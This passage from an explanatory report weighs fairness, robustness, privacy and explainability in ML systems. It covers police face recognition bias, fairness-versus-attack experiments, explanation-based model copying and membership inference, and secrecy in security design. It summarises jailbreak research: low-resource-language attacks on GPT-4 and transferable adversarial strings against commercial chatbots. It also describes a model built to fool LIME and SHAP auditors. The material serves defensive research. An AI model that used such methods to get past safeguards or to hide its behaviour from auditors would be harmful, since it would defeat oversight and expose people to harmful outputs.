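Outdated software may have been part of the problem. The database ran version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A Cognitec manager told the publication that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. Cognitec has an interest in saying so, but if the claim is true, a routine update would have made the system fairer and reduced false leads.

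The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from another company, IDEMIA. In December 2025 it said police would test the replacement in operation early in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says forces can introduce it from 2027. In 2025 the Home Office said the algorithm could be used "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance", but a year later it made the broader claim that the algorithm was "without bias". The first statement is more informative because it makes clear that the result depends on the setting.

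A finding of "no significant variation" can also miss real differences. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software gave false leads in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for white people, but the laboratory did not find the differences at that setting statistically significant. A larger test might have confirmed them. The same caution applies to Apollo 4, a system for scanning live video. The police body Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences at two of the three thresholds for which the laboratory considered fairness in operation. Apollo 4's result is still much better than the old database software's at 0.80, which suggests that very large gaps are avoidable.

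The government now plans to require independent testing of police technology for bias by age, sex and race, and to create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. Essex Police paused its live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

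### Do human checks close the gap?

The Home Office's main reply to the test results was that officers review every match. This is a fair point about the system as a whole, since a false match that an operator rejects harms nobody. But the checks have to work, and even good ones may leave the inequality in place. If operators rejected 95% of false leads in every group, the 990 searches for Black women would fall to about 50 and the 4 for white people to less than one, leaving the ratio unchanged.

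His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary examined the checks and published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR, or retrospective facial recognition, searches using images taken earlier. Some investigators acted on potential matches without making enough other enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users had submitted images that were blurred or showed several faces.

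The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match for officers to check. Incomplete records make it harder to find out later how many of the matches were wrong. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

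Incorrect matches harm the wrong suspect and also weaken security. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told the journalists that they divert police resources. While officers investigate a lookalike, the offender remains free. In this case, a fairer algorithm with the same rate of correct matches would make the police more effective.

### Language models with uneven protection

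Language models can have the same kind of weakness when their safeguards, the training and filters that stop them from helping with harmful requests, work better in some languages than in others. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach tested 520 harmful requests on OpenAI's GPT-4. In English, fewer than 1% got a harmful answer. When they tried each request in several languages with little training text, 79% got a harmful answer in at least one language. The same procedure with widely used languages succeeded for 11% of requests.

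GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current models, but the reason for concern is still valid. In face verification, the people whom the system protects less well bear most of the risk. With a language model, an attacker can exploit the language with the weakest safeguards without belonging to the community that speaks it, and the victims can be anywhere. A developer who improves the safeguards in a neglected language therefore protects English speakers too. An average over all users would hardly reveal the problem, because few of them write in that language.

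The subject of a request can also affect how secure a model's code is. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that 19% of the programs written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had security vulnerabilities when the request contained no politically sensitive detail. The figure rose to 27.2% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location should have no bearing on how to write secure code.

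CrowdStrike suggested that the effect might be an unintended result of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political positions, but had not established the cause. Testers could have found the gap by checking for unequal treatment, but not by testing only ordinary coding requests.

### Equal error rates can be equally bad

Without its gap, DeepSeek-R1 would still write almost one program in five insecurely, and the gap would also disappear if the model wrote worse code for everyone. The bank could likewise make its login fair by letting strangers into group A's accounts 1% of the time. A gap in error rates reveals a weakness only because the better-served group shows that a lower rate is possible. Once the rates are equal, comparing them doesn't show whether they are acceptable.

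The police data show how misleading the ratio of false positive rates can be. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people was nearly 140 times that for white people. At 0.70, it was only 4.4 times as high. The lower threshold looks fairer by the ratio, but it is worse for both groups, raising the expected false leads per 10,000 searches from 550 to 5,100 for Black people and from 4 to 1,160 for white people. The difference between the rates, another common measure of fairness, grows from about 5 percentage points to 39, so the higher threshold is fairer by that measure.

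Equal error rates also don't change whom the police choose to search. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), again drawing on the Guardian, reports that ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people South Wales officers selected for smartphone face checks in 2025, but only about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested. An algorithm with the same error rates for every group would still expose them to more false matches per head. The National Physical Laboratory found that the mix of people in the probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's own bias.

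A ceiling on every group's error rate is a better requirement than a limit on the gap between groups. If the bank had to keep false matches below 0.1% for each group, it could not pass by hiding group B's high rate in an overall average or by weakening the protection of group A. The bank would need enough test images from each group to measure such a low rate, and collecting them is expensive for small groups. It would still need separate tests for masks, stolen photographs and any other attack in its threat model.

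## Does making a model fairer make it harder to attack?

A developer may need a fairness intervention to bring every group's error rate below a set limit, and that intervention can also affect how well the model resists attacks. Most published experiments found fairer models easier to attack, but there are few such experiments, and one of the largest found partly the opposite.

### Where developers intervene

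*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) sorts fairness interventions by when they happen. Before training, a developer can balance the data, for example by giving more weight to records from a small group. During training, they can penalise the model for unequal results. After training, they can leave the model unchanged and use its scores differently, for example by setting a separate approval threshold for each group.

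Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, write the penalty used during training like this:

minimise L(D) + λ Σ |L(D_a) − L(D)|

L(D) is the average loss over the whole training set, L(D_a) is the average loss for group a, and λ sets how heavily inequality is penalized. Suppose two groups of equal size have losses of 0.20 and 0.40. The overall loss is 0.30, each group differs from it by 0.10, and with λ = 1 the total is 0.50. A model with a loss of 0.34 in both groups has a total of 0.34, so it is better under this training objective, even though its loss is higher overall and for the first group.

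### What happens to each attack

Duddu and colleagues collected published experiments on group fairness, which requires a model to treat groups alike on some measure, and recorded whether each attack became easier or harder.

| Attack | Against a fairer model | Evidence in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Easier | One study |
| Poisoning | Easier | Four studies |
| Membership inference | Easier | Two studies |
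| Inferring a sensitive attribute, such as race | Usually harder | One study, with one exception |
| Reconstructing a person's record from the model's output | Harder if the record is short | The survey's own experiment |
| Model extraction | Unknown | None |

The poisoning result needs careful interpretation, because the attackers in those studies were trying to make the model unfair again, and a fair model has more fairness to lose. Balancing the data could also help a poisoner by giving corrupted records more weight. Suppose a training set has 900 records from group A and 100 from group B, and an attacker has corrupted ten of the records in B. Without reweighting, those ten carry 1% of the total weight. If the developer reweights the data so that both groups count equally, they carry 5%.

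Fairness can hide sensitive attributes by making predictions less informative about them. If a model approves men and women at the same rate, an attacker learns little about an applicant's sex from an approval. The survey describes one exception, an attack that recovered sensitive attributes from fair models, but the attacker had to know which fairness method the developer had used and its settings.

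For the reconstruction test, Duddu and colleagues trained models on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The attacker saw only the prediction and tried to recover the person's ten recorded attributes. Fairness training raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95, but made no significant difference with 20 or 30 attributes. The training made the model much fairer, raising the ratio between the sexes' rates of positive predictions from about 30% to 91%. But accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%, so some of the attacker's difficulty may reflect a less informative model.

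### Why distance from the boundary matters

In the earlier example of a linear classifier, the weaker attacker could flip only the answers whose scores were close to zero, the decision boundary between the classifier's two answers. Tran and colleagues use a classifier with only one input number to show how fairness can shorten the average distance to a classifier's decision boundary.

Imagine an age check that gives each face a score and admits anyone above a threshold. Minors' scores centre on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. Adults' scores centre on 1 but vary twice as much, with a standard deviation of 2. Equal numbers of each use the check. The most accurate threshold is where the two bell curves cross, at about 0.24. Here "fair" means wrong equally often about minors and adults, so the fair threshold must lie the same number of standard deviations from both centres:

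θ + 1 = (1 − θ)/2, which gives θ = −1/3

The fair threshold is lower and falls among the minors' tightly packed scores. We assume an attacker can move any score by up to 0.25 in whichever direction does harm.

| | Most accurate threshold (0.24) | Fair threshold (−0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Minors admitted | 10.8% | 25.2% |
| Adults refused | 35.2% | 25.2% |
| Average error | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| Minors admitted, under attack | 16.2% | 33.8% |
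| Adults refused, under attack | 39.9% | 29.4% |
| Average error, under attack | 28.0% | 31.6% |

The attack adds about five points to the average error at the accurate threshold and more than six at the fair one. Tran and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the attack generally adds more error at the fair threshold, within limits on the size of the attack and on how much the two spreads differ. They also prove that the most accurate threshold lies between the fair one and the one that best resists attack, so moving from the accurate threshold toward the fair one moves away from the most robust one.

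But the average doesn't show how each group fares. Under attack, the worse-served group has an error rate of 39.9% at the accurate threshold and 33.8% at the fair one, so a limit on each group's error rate would favour the fair threshold.

The effect of fairness on security also depends on what the attacker wants. Few adults will disguise themselves to be refused, so the more likely attacker is a minor who wants to get in. The fair threshold roughly doubles that minor's chance of success, from 16.2% at the accurate threshold to 33.8%. If minors' scores were more variable than adults', the fair threshold would instead reduce a minor's chance from 39.9% to 29.4%.

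The conflict also depends on the quality of the score. If a better model reduced the adults' standard deviation to 1, the accurate, fair and robust thresholds would all be zero. Both groups would have an error rate of 15.9%, or 22.7% under attack, which is better than every average in the table.

Tran and colleagues treat the two classes as the two groups, which simplifies the mathematics but doesn't match most fairness questions about race or sex. They therefore also trained neural networks on face images with several fairness methods, tested them against several attacks, and again found that the fairer models were easier to fool. They see this as a reason for more research and warn against reading it as advice to avoid fairness.

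### Memorising the minority

Besides moving a threshold, a neural network can bend its decision boundary around a single unusual record so that it classifies the record correctly, but the record then lies close to the boundary. Duddu and colleagues suggest that such memorisation connects several of the attacks. A network trained to perform as well on a small group as on others may memorise some of the group's members instead of learning a pattern that fits them. Those records are easier to push over the boundary, and the model's behaviour on them reveals that they were in its training data.

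Researchers measure memorisation by training models with and without a record and comparing how often they get it right. If they get it right 95% of the time when trained on it and 40% of the time otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.55. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, point out that both valid but unusual cases and plain errors, such as wrong labels, score highly. Memorising the unusual cases can make a model fairer, though somewhat less robust and private, while memorising the errors has no benefit. A defence that suppresses both will tend to discard the records of people whom fairness was meant to help.

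The account is plausible, but Duddu and colleagues say their framework shows correlation, not causation. It also doesn't predict the poisoning results, for which they found too few common factors.

### Does fairness expose people in the training data?

The best direct evidence for memorisation comes from Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*. They generated 2,500 artificial records in four subgroups, one for each combination of group and correct label. The smallest subgroup had about 50 records, half of them used for training. They trained small neural networks with and without a fairness constraint that required similar false positive and false negative rates in both groups. They then ran membership inference attacks on both kinds of network, using a separate loss threshold for each subgroup.

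In the smallest subgroup, the attacker guessed correctly 61.8% of the time against ordinary models and 69.2% against fair ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. For one record, the attacker's accuracy rose from 63% to 93%. In the other three subgroups, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

The fairness results also suggest that the models memorised their training data. On that data, the constraint cut the largest gap in error rates from 37 percentage points to 0.1. On new data, the gap fell only from 43 points to 27.5. The gain in fairness was mostly limited to people in the training data, and it reduced the privacy of those in the smallest subgroup.

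Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* that the earlier work relied mainly on decision trees, tried neural networks only on artificial data and used one type of attack. They tested more than 400 models in 128 settings, using three collections of face photographs, five fairness methods and up to six attacks. They produced biased models by skewing the training data, usually nine to one between men and women or between other groups. They then applied a fairness method and attacked both the original and modified versions.

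Existing attacks did worse against the fair models. The table gives results for networks that detected whether a celebrity was smiling, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The last column covers a new attack that compares the fair model's outputs with those of the earlier, biased model.

| | Biased model | Fair model | Both models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership guessed correctly | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
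| Training records found, with 0.1% false alarms | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Sex guessed correctly from the model's scores | 56.5% | 47.5% | 75.2% |

Tian and colleagues attribute the results in the first two columns to lower confidence. The fairness methods made the models less sure about most of their training data, so those records stood out less. Comparing a model's answers before and after a developer corrects its bias works because the answers shift differently for training records than for unfamiliar ones. An attacker could get both sets of answers by saving a commercial model's answers over time, or by reporting its bias and waiting for the company to fix it.

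The new attack guesses membership correctly 60.6% of the time, only slightly more than the 59.8% against the biased model alone. The danger to sensitive attributes looks much more serious. Some of the gain may have little to do with fairness, since an attacker with two versions of any model has more information than an attacker with one.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Chang and Shokri's experiment, the average rise weighted by subgroup size is only about 0.2 percentage points, because the badly affected subgroup made up about 2% of the data. Tian and colleagues' main figures cover all records together, so they could miss a similar rise in a small group. On this evidence, fairness training can make membership easier to infer for people in the smallest group, even when it becomes no easier, or harder, to infer for the average person.

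### When security measures widen the gaps

Defences against attack can also make a model less fair. Adversarial training, the main defence against evasion, alters the training inputs in the most damaging way the threat model allows and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The model usually becomes less accurate on unaltered inputs, and it loses more accuracy on some classes or groups than on others. Duddu and colleagues found that these gaps grow as the developer defends against larger changes, and that more data or a bigger model doesn't remove them. Most of this evidence compares classes of object, such as different animals, so it is weaker evidence about fairness between groups of people.

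Differential privacy, the standard defence against membership inference, has a clearer effect on people. It limits how much any one record can influence a model. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results of the training procedure M,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that the result would be nearly as likely without that record. (This ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the ε that measures the size of an evasion attack.) Developers usually meet the condition by limiting each record's influence on the model during training, which is called clipping, and by adding random noise.

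Cresswell identifies clipping as the main source of unfairness. Suppose a typical record has an influence of 0.8 on the model, and an unusual record that the model gets badly wrong has an influence of 4. Capping influence at 1 reduces the unusual record's influence from five times the typical record's to 1.25 times, so the model learns far less from its mistake. Small groups tend to have more of these unusual records.

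Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that networks that classified faces by gender were much less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and that the gap was larger with differential privacy than without. Researchers soon began looking for remedies, as in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020).

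Defending a fair model against attack can make it less fair. Differential privacy cut the success of Tian and colleagues' comparison attack from 60.6% to 53.4% for membership and from 75.2% to 57.3% for sex, but a developer who adds it has to check that the original gap hasn't returned. Filters against poisoning carry a similar risk. They remove records that look unlike the rest, and Duddu and colleagues report that these are disproportionately records from minorities.

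### Which conflicts can developers avoid?

Some conflicts come from how developers combine their methods. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024), Duddu, Zhang and Asokan propose a way to predict these conflicts without testing every combination. A developer notes the stage at which each defence acts, then checks whether an earlier defence relies on a weakness that a later one removes. For example, some companies plant odd records in their training data so they can later recognise a stolen copy of the model. This watermark works much like poisoning, so a later defence against poisoning may erase it. The same procedure can handle three defences at once.

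Such predictions need testing, however. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, surveyed 35 defences, got 11 of them working in a common system and ran more than 700 combinations. The results confirmed most earlier findings on pairs of defences but contradicted three. They also depended heavily on when each defence was applied. Removing suspicious records before training worked well with adversarial training, but repairing the model against poisoning after training conflicted with adversarial training. In some combinations, even the order of two steps within the same stage changed the result.

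None of their published results includes a fairness intervention, and the tests used one small network on a standard set of animal and vehicle images. Still, the timing of an intervention probably matters for fairness too. Adjusting only the thresholds after training can't make the model memorise anyone's data, but it can still help an evader, as the age check shows.

The comparison attack is the easiest to prevent. Tian and colleagues suggest keeping the biased version's predictions from attackers, rounding the scores, or releasing only the final answer. None of this helps if an attacker has already saved the old scores, and limiting the scores is a problem for some users, such as doctors, who need to know how confident the model is.

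Collecting more data can also help, depending on whose data it is. Duddu and colleagues reported that the membership risk of fair models rose as the training set grew if the minority's share stayed the same. Adding records from the small group would address the problem more directly, since the model would depend less on memorising the few it has. The hardest conflict to avoid is in the age check, where the score is fixed and the developer can only choose a threshold. A more informative score would help both groups more than any threshold could.

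### From small classifiers to deployed systems

Nearly all of these experiments used classifiers small enough to train many times. Tian and colleagues' main network had six layers. They found the same pattern in two larger standard designs, which is somewhat reassuring, but those are also small by current standards. The pattern may not carry over to larger models, and the sizes of the effects are even less likely to, because they depend on how skewed the data are, how small the smallest group is and which fairness method the developer chose.

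The attackers in these studies had advantages, too. Chang and Shokri gave their attackers the best possible threshold for each subgroup, which a real attacker could find only if they already knew the training data. Tian and colleagues' attackers had a dataset resembling the original one. A deployed system may also limit queries, hide its scores or send doubtful cases to a person. But real attackers have some advantages that these didn't, such as time to watch a model change over several versions.

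A bank's credit model is fairly similar to the systems in these studies because it sorts people into two classes and the bank can compare error rates between groups. A chatbot is much less similar. It has no single error rate to equalise, and Duddu and colleagues note that memorisation in such models takes the form of word-for-word copying of training data. They think their framework could extend to these models, but researchers would first have to establish which defences and risks affect one another in them.

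The results also cover only one way of making a model fairer, which is to constrain a model that already performs worse on one group than another. Better face recognition software can reduce false matches for the worst-served group without making anyone else worse off, and nothing in these experiments suggests that such an improvement helps attackers. For any particular system, Cresswell advises deciding beforehand which properties matter most and measuring all of them after every change. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences and risks interact, should make that easier.

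## Do explanations of a model's decisions help attackers?

Unlike a fairness intervention, an explanation usually leaves the model and its decisions unchanged, but it gives people more information about them, and some of those people may be attackers. Duddu and colleagues found studies in which explanations made evasion, poisoning, model extraction and membership inference easier, and others in which explanations helped people detect discrimination. The benefit to attackers ranges from no detectable gain to needing at least a thousand times fewer queries.

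### What an explanation reveals

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 4 points for every £1,000 of income, takes away 3 for every £1,000 of debt, adds 2 for every year of credit history, and approves anyone with at least 100 points. The average applicant earns £40,000, owes £8,000 and has seven years of history, which comes to 150 points. One applicant earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has two years of history. She scores 94, and the bank refuses her. It could tell her any of the following:

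| Type of information | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|
| Decision only | Refused |
| Feature importance | Compared with the average applicant: income −40, credit history −10, debt −6 |
| Gradient | +4 per £1,000 of income, −3 per £1,000 of debt, +2 per year of history |
| Counterfactual | With £1,500 more income, you would have been approved |

Feature importance divides a model's result among its input features. Two methods, SHAP and LIME, dominate the research. SHAP takes the difference between the model's score for one case and its average score, and divides it among the features using a rule from game theory. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's answer for each, and fits a simple linear formula to those answers.

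A gradient lists how quickly the score changes as each input changes. In a linear model like this one, these rates are the weights, so one gradient reveals all three. An attacker who sees only scores gets one equation per query and needs three queries to find three weights. An attacker who sees only "approved" or "refused" learns even less from each query, because many sets of weights would give the same answer.

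A counterfactual is the smallest change that would alter the decision. Here it gives the attacker a point exactly on the decision boundary, which they would otherwise have to search for. It is also very close to the change an evasion attacker looks for. An applicant who learns that £1,500 more income would alter the decision can try to earn it, but can also falsely claim it.

### How attackers obtain explanations

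Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen studies copied models, nine inferred whether particular records were in the training data, and four reconstructed private information about individuals (one study did two of these). The reviewers identified five ways for an attacker to obtain an explanation, illustrated below with hypothetical examples.

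| Source of the explanation | Example at a bank | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | An attacker poses as a customer and asks for explanations | Release less detail and limit queries |
| The attacker constructs it | The bank returns only predictions, and the attacker builds an explanation from them | Protect the predictions too |
| Another person's explanation leaks | A customer posts hers online, or a thief steals it | Store explanations securely and delete them early |
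| Privileged access | An employee misuses internal debugging tools | Restrict access to the model and its training data |
| A published summary of the model | The bank releases a simple approximation of its real model | Test the summary for leaks before release |

Switching off explanations doesn't remove the risk, since attackers in one of the studies kept part of the advantage by building their own. The usual label "black-box" can also mislead, because it may describe a service that keeps its parameters secret but returns gradients that nearly reveal them.

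### Copying a model

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, trained copies of image classifiers with and without access to gradients. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy on test images after ten queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. Copying a similar network for colour photographs took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. The simplest network could be copied with a single gradient query, about a thousandth of the number needed without gradients. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

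A gradient for one digit image contains at least 784 numbers, one for each pixel, so ten queries return at least 7,840 numbers. The number of queries still matters because many services limit it. Even with gradients, an attack can require millions of queries. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, gradients reduced the number of queries needed to make a copy with 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million.

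In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) copied a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Their attacker knew how common each value of each attribute was, but not how the attributes were related. After 1,000 queries, the copy's predictions matched the original's on roughly 93% of test cases. Attackers who knew nothing about the data reached 84% to 86%.

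An explanation can help an attacker even when it is of little use to the person who receives it. One counterfactual in the study changed the record of a 33-year-old woman with a two-year college degree to show a doctorate, a capital gain of $33,703 and one hour less work a week. She could hardly act on that, but someone copying the model gains a labelled example from the other side of the decision boundary.

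Oksuz and colleagues describe later attacks that recover decision trees and linear classifiers exactly, provided the service returns the closest possible counterfactuals.

### Exposing people's data

Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the records a model learns from, although unusual records that the model memorises can end up close to the boundary. An explanation can reveal how close a record is. For example, a small change in the input often has a larger effect near the boundary, so the gradient is larger there.

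In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) used gradient explanations to infer whether a record was in a model's training data. The attack worked on models trained on shopping histories and Texas hospital stays. It did no better than guessing for census records and diabetic patients, where the models had not overfitted, and it was ineffective on images. Even where the attack worked, gradients gave no detectable advantage to an attacker who already knew the model's loss on the record.

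LIME explanations gave these attackers no advantage either. But Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) later used LIME in *XposedMIA* to estimate a record's distance from the boundary and infer membership, with success rates of up to 95% from a single query per person. Their attacker must first know the membership of a small set of records, as few as 30. The failure of one earlier attack is therefore poor evidence that LIME is safe.

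Some explanations show users the training records that most influenced a decision, which directly reveals that those records were in the training set. Shokri and colleagues used these explanations to reconstruct almost entire datasets when the records had many attributes. Records from minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence on the model.

An explanation can also reveal private data about the person it describes, even if the model never trained on her data. In the loan example, anyone who knows that income has a weight of 4 and averages £40,000 can work out from the −40 in the applicant's explanation that she earns £30,000. According to Oksuz and colleagues, researchers have proved that exact SHAP values from a linear model allow an attacker to reconstruct such data perfectly. Others recovered customers' data, less perfectly, from explanations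 produced with Google, Microsoft and IBM services.

### How much does the explanation add?

An attack that uses an explanation might have worked without it. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define marginal leakage as the attack's success with the explanation minus its success without it:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M measures the success of attack A, o is the model's ordinary output, and e is the explanation. K, what the attacker already knows, and Q, the number of queries, must be the same in both tests.

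Few studies make such a clean comparison. In one that comes close, researchers trained copies of a model on predictions alone and on predictions with explanations. The explanations raised the copies' accuracy by as much as 1.25 percentage points for handwritten digits and 9.25 for small colour photographs. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain in *Explanations Leak*, where they inferred whether records belonged to a dataset of brainwave recordings. Oksuz and colleagues report that counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%.

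Other studies change several things at once. In one membership attack, researchers used explanations to choose which parts of an image to disturb, then queried the model repeatedly. The attack worked well, but a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the repeated queries explain part of its success.

The comparison in Aïvodji and colleagues' study has a different problem, which is that a better ordinary attack might have closed some of the gap. Their ordinary attack on the census model used 8,059 queries, but its copy agreed with the original on only 81% of cases. The copy was 76% accurate, about what a model would get by predicting the lower income for everybody. The counterfactual attack's data are automatically balanced, because each counterfactual comes with an example of the opposite outcome.

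The results also don't support ranking types of explanation by danger, because the risk depends on whether an explanation contains the information the attack needs. Gradients can almost fully reveal a simple model yet reveal nothing about who was in a hospital's training data. In one test on credit data, counterfactuals let an attacker identify about 5% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, but in several tests on other datasets the same approach was close to guessing. LIME and SHAP helped attackers copy a small medical model with 100 queries, but pixel-by-pixel versions were useless for copying an image model.

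### What explanations help defenders find

The 25 studies can't show whether explanations do more harm than good, because Oksuz and colleagues selected only studies that included attacks. A fair assessment would also count the faults that explanations helped people find and repair.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of the benefit. The researchers built a deliberately racist model that classified defendants in Florida as high-risk if they were African American and low-risk otherwise. LIME and SHAP both identified race as the most important feature. An auditor who saw those explanations would have had good reason to reject the model.

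The same kind of check can reveal errors and reliance on irrelevant features. Suppose a fraud detector has learned to trust payments with a certain reference format because no fraudster used it last year. A criminal could easily copy the format. If an explanation reveals this dependence to the developer before a criminal exploits it, the developer can retrain the detector to remove it. Such checks may be less dependable for some groups of people than for others, since Duddu and colleagues report that explanation quality can vary between groups.

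A developer can do all this without releasing explanations to customers, and so get much of the security benefit without the risks of making explanations public. But developers can't always withhold them. Hamdache and colleagues point out that US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

### Can the explanation itself be trusted?

Slack and colleagues then disguised their racist model. LIME and SHAP both test a model on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble data from any real person. The disguised model detected these inputs and based its answers to them on a harmless, made-up feature. It still used race to judge real defendants.

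With the disguise in place, LIME ranked the harmless feature as the most important for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84% of them. The version built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions about real defendants as the openly racist model, and the version built to fool SHAP matched it 91% of the time.

In this case the attacker is the model's owner, who wants to deceive a regulator or customer. Aïvodji and colleagues describe a related trick called fairwashing, in which a company generates many simple approximations of its model and presents one that looks fair. Duddu and colleagues also list attacks in which an outsider poisons the training data so that the explanations hide discrimination.

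Auditors can make deception harder. A model disguised to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, and *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) found that some combinations of the two methods were substantially better at detecting hidden bias. A simpler check is to count the model's decisions about real people by race, without using the explanations. The disguise leaves all or most of those decisions unchanged, so the bias would still be obvious. But the auditor needs realistic records that include race, and some assurance that the company will deploy the model it submitted.

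### Defences and what they cost

Oksuz and colleagues note that when a developer trains a model with differential privacy, the guarantee for the training records also covers every explanation computed from the model alone. It doesn't protect a loan applicant whose income an attacker can work out from the explanation of her loan decision, because her record isn't in the training data. It also doesn't prevent anyone from copying the model.

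Differential privacy can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. One study in the review found that practical settings reduced membership inference but could substantially damage the model's accuracy and its explanations. The noise that differential privacy adds can also move the decision boundary, which makes a counterfactual less useful as advice. Ezzeddine and colleagues combine differential privacy with training on a smaller set of especially informative records, which exposes fewer people. They measure privacy, accuracy and the quality of counterfactuals together, because improving one can harm another.

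Developers can instead alter the explanation before releasing it. *DeepLeak* (2026) tested defences that cap large values, hide some values or add noise. According to Oksuz and colleagues' summary, these reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. That is a good trade-off if the measure of usefulness captures what people need. The result concerns membership inference and may not apply to copying. In a separate test, small changes to explanations altered a copied model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

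Attackers can use explanations to help identify training records even when a model's predictions are protected. One defence disguises the model's confidence scores to hinder membership attacks. Attackers who also had explanations could still rank a random training record above a random outside record about 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Limiting queries slows attackers down, but it works less well when each answer reveals more. Aïvodji and colleagues got above 90% agreement on the census data with 250 queries when the attacker had similar data, and they warn that so few queries could look like normal use. An attacker could also spread them over several accounts.

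The most direct defence is to release less. The bank could tell the refused applicant that her income counted most against her, without revealing the −40 or the counterfactual. An attacker would learn much less from that, but the applicant wouldn't find out that another £1,500 would have been enough.

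## Does publishing information about AI systems make them more secure?

Explanations can help attackers, but cryptographers have long avoided relying on secret designs for security. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in minutes but can't quickly replace a cipher machine that the enemy has captured. Publishing the design also lets outside experts look for flaws in it.

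### What is the key in a machine-learning model?

A good key is hard to guess and easy to replace. A common length is 128 bits, which allows 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, different keys. An attacker who tried a billion keys a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all, and each wrong guess would rule out only one key.

A model's closest equivalent to a key is its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which many companies keep secret. Weights make a poor key because each answer from the model reveals something about them, as the attacks that copy models showed. Replacing them means retraining the model, which is expensive for a large one, and the new model may well have the same weaknesses because it learned from similar data.

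Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't by itself protect it against evasion, because an attacker may be able to develop the attack on open models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open models to find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. The same strings also worked on commercial chatbots with secret weights, at rates from about 2% for Anthropic's Claude 2 to more than 80% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, though these chatbots' models are long out of date.

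Differential privacy fits Kerckhoffs's principle much better. Its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the training method, the privacy budget and the final weights, as long as the random noise added during training stays secret, like a cryptographic key. No widely used defence against evasion has an equivalent, so a developer who publishes details of a model can't rely on keeping one small secret to prevent evasion.

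### Official advice to share and to withhold

Government advice on this seems to conflict. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American cyber security agencies, NCSC and CISA, published in 2023 with partners from 16 other countries, calls for "radical transparency and accountability". But NCSC's *Machine learning principles* tells developers to "minimise an adversary's knowledge", advice NCSC first gave in 2022.

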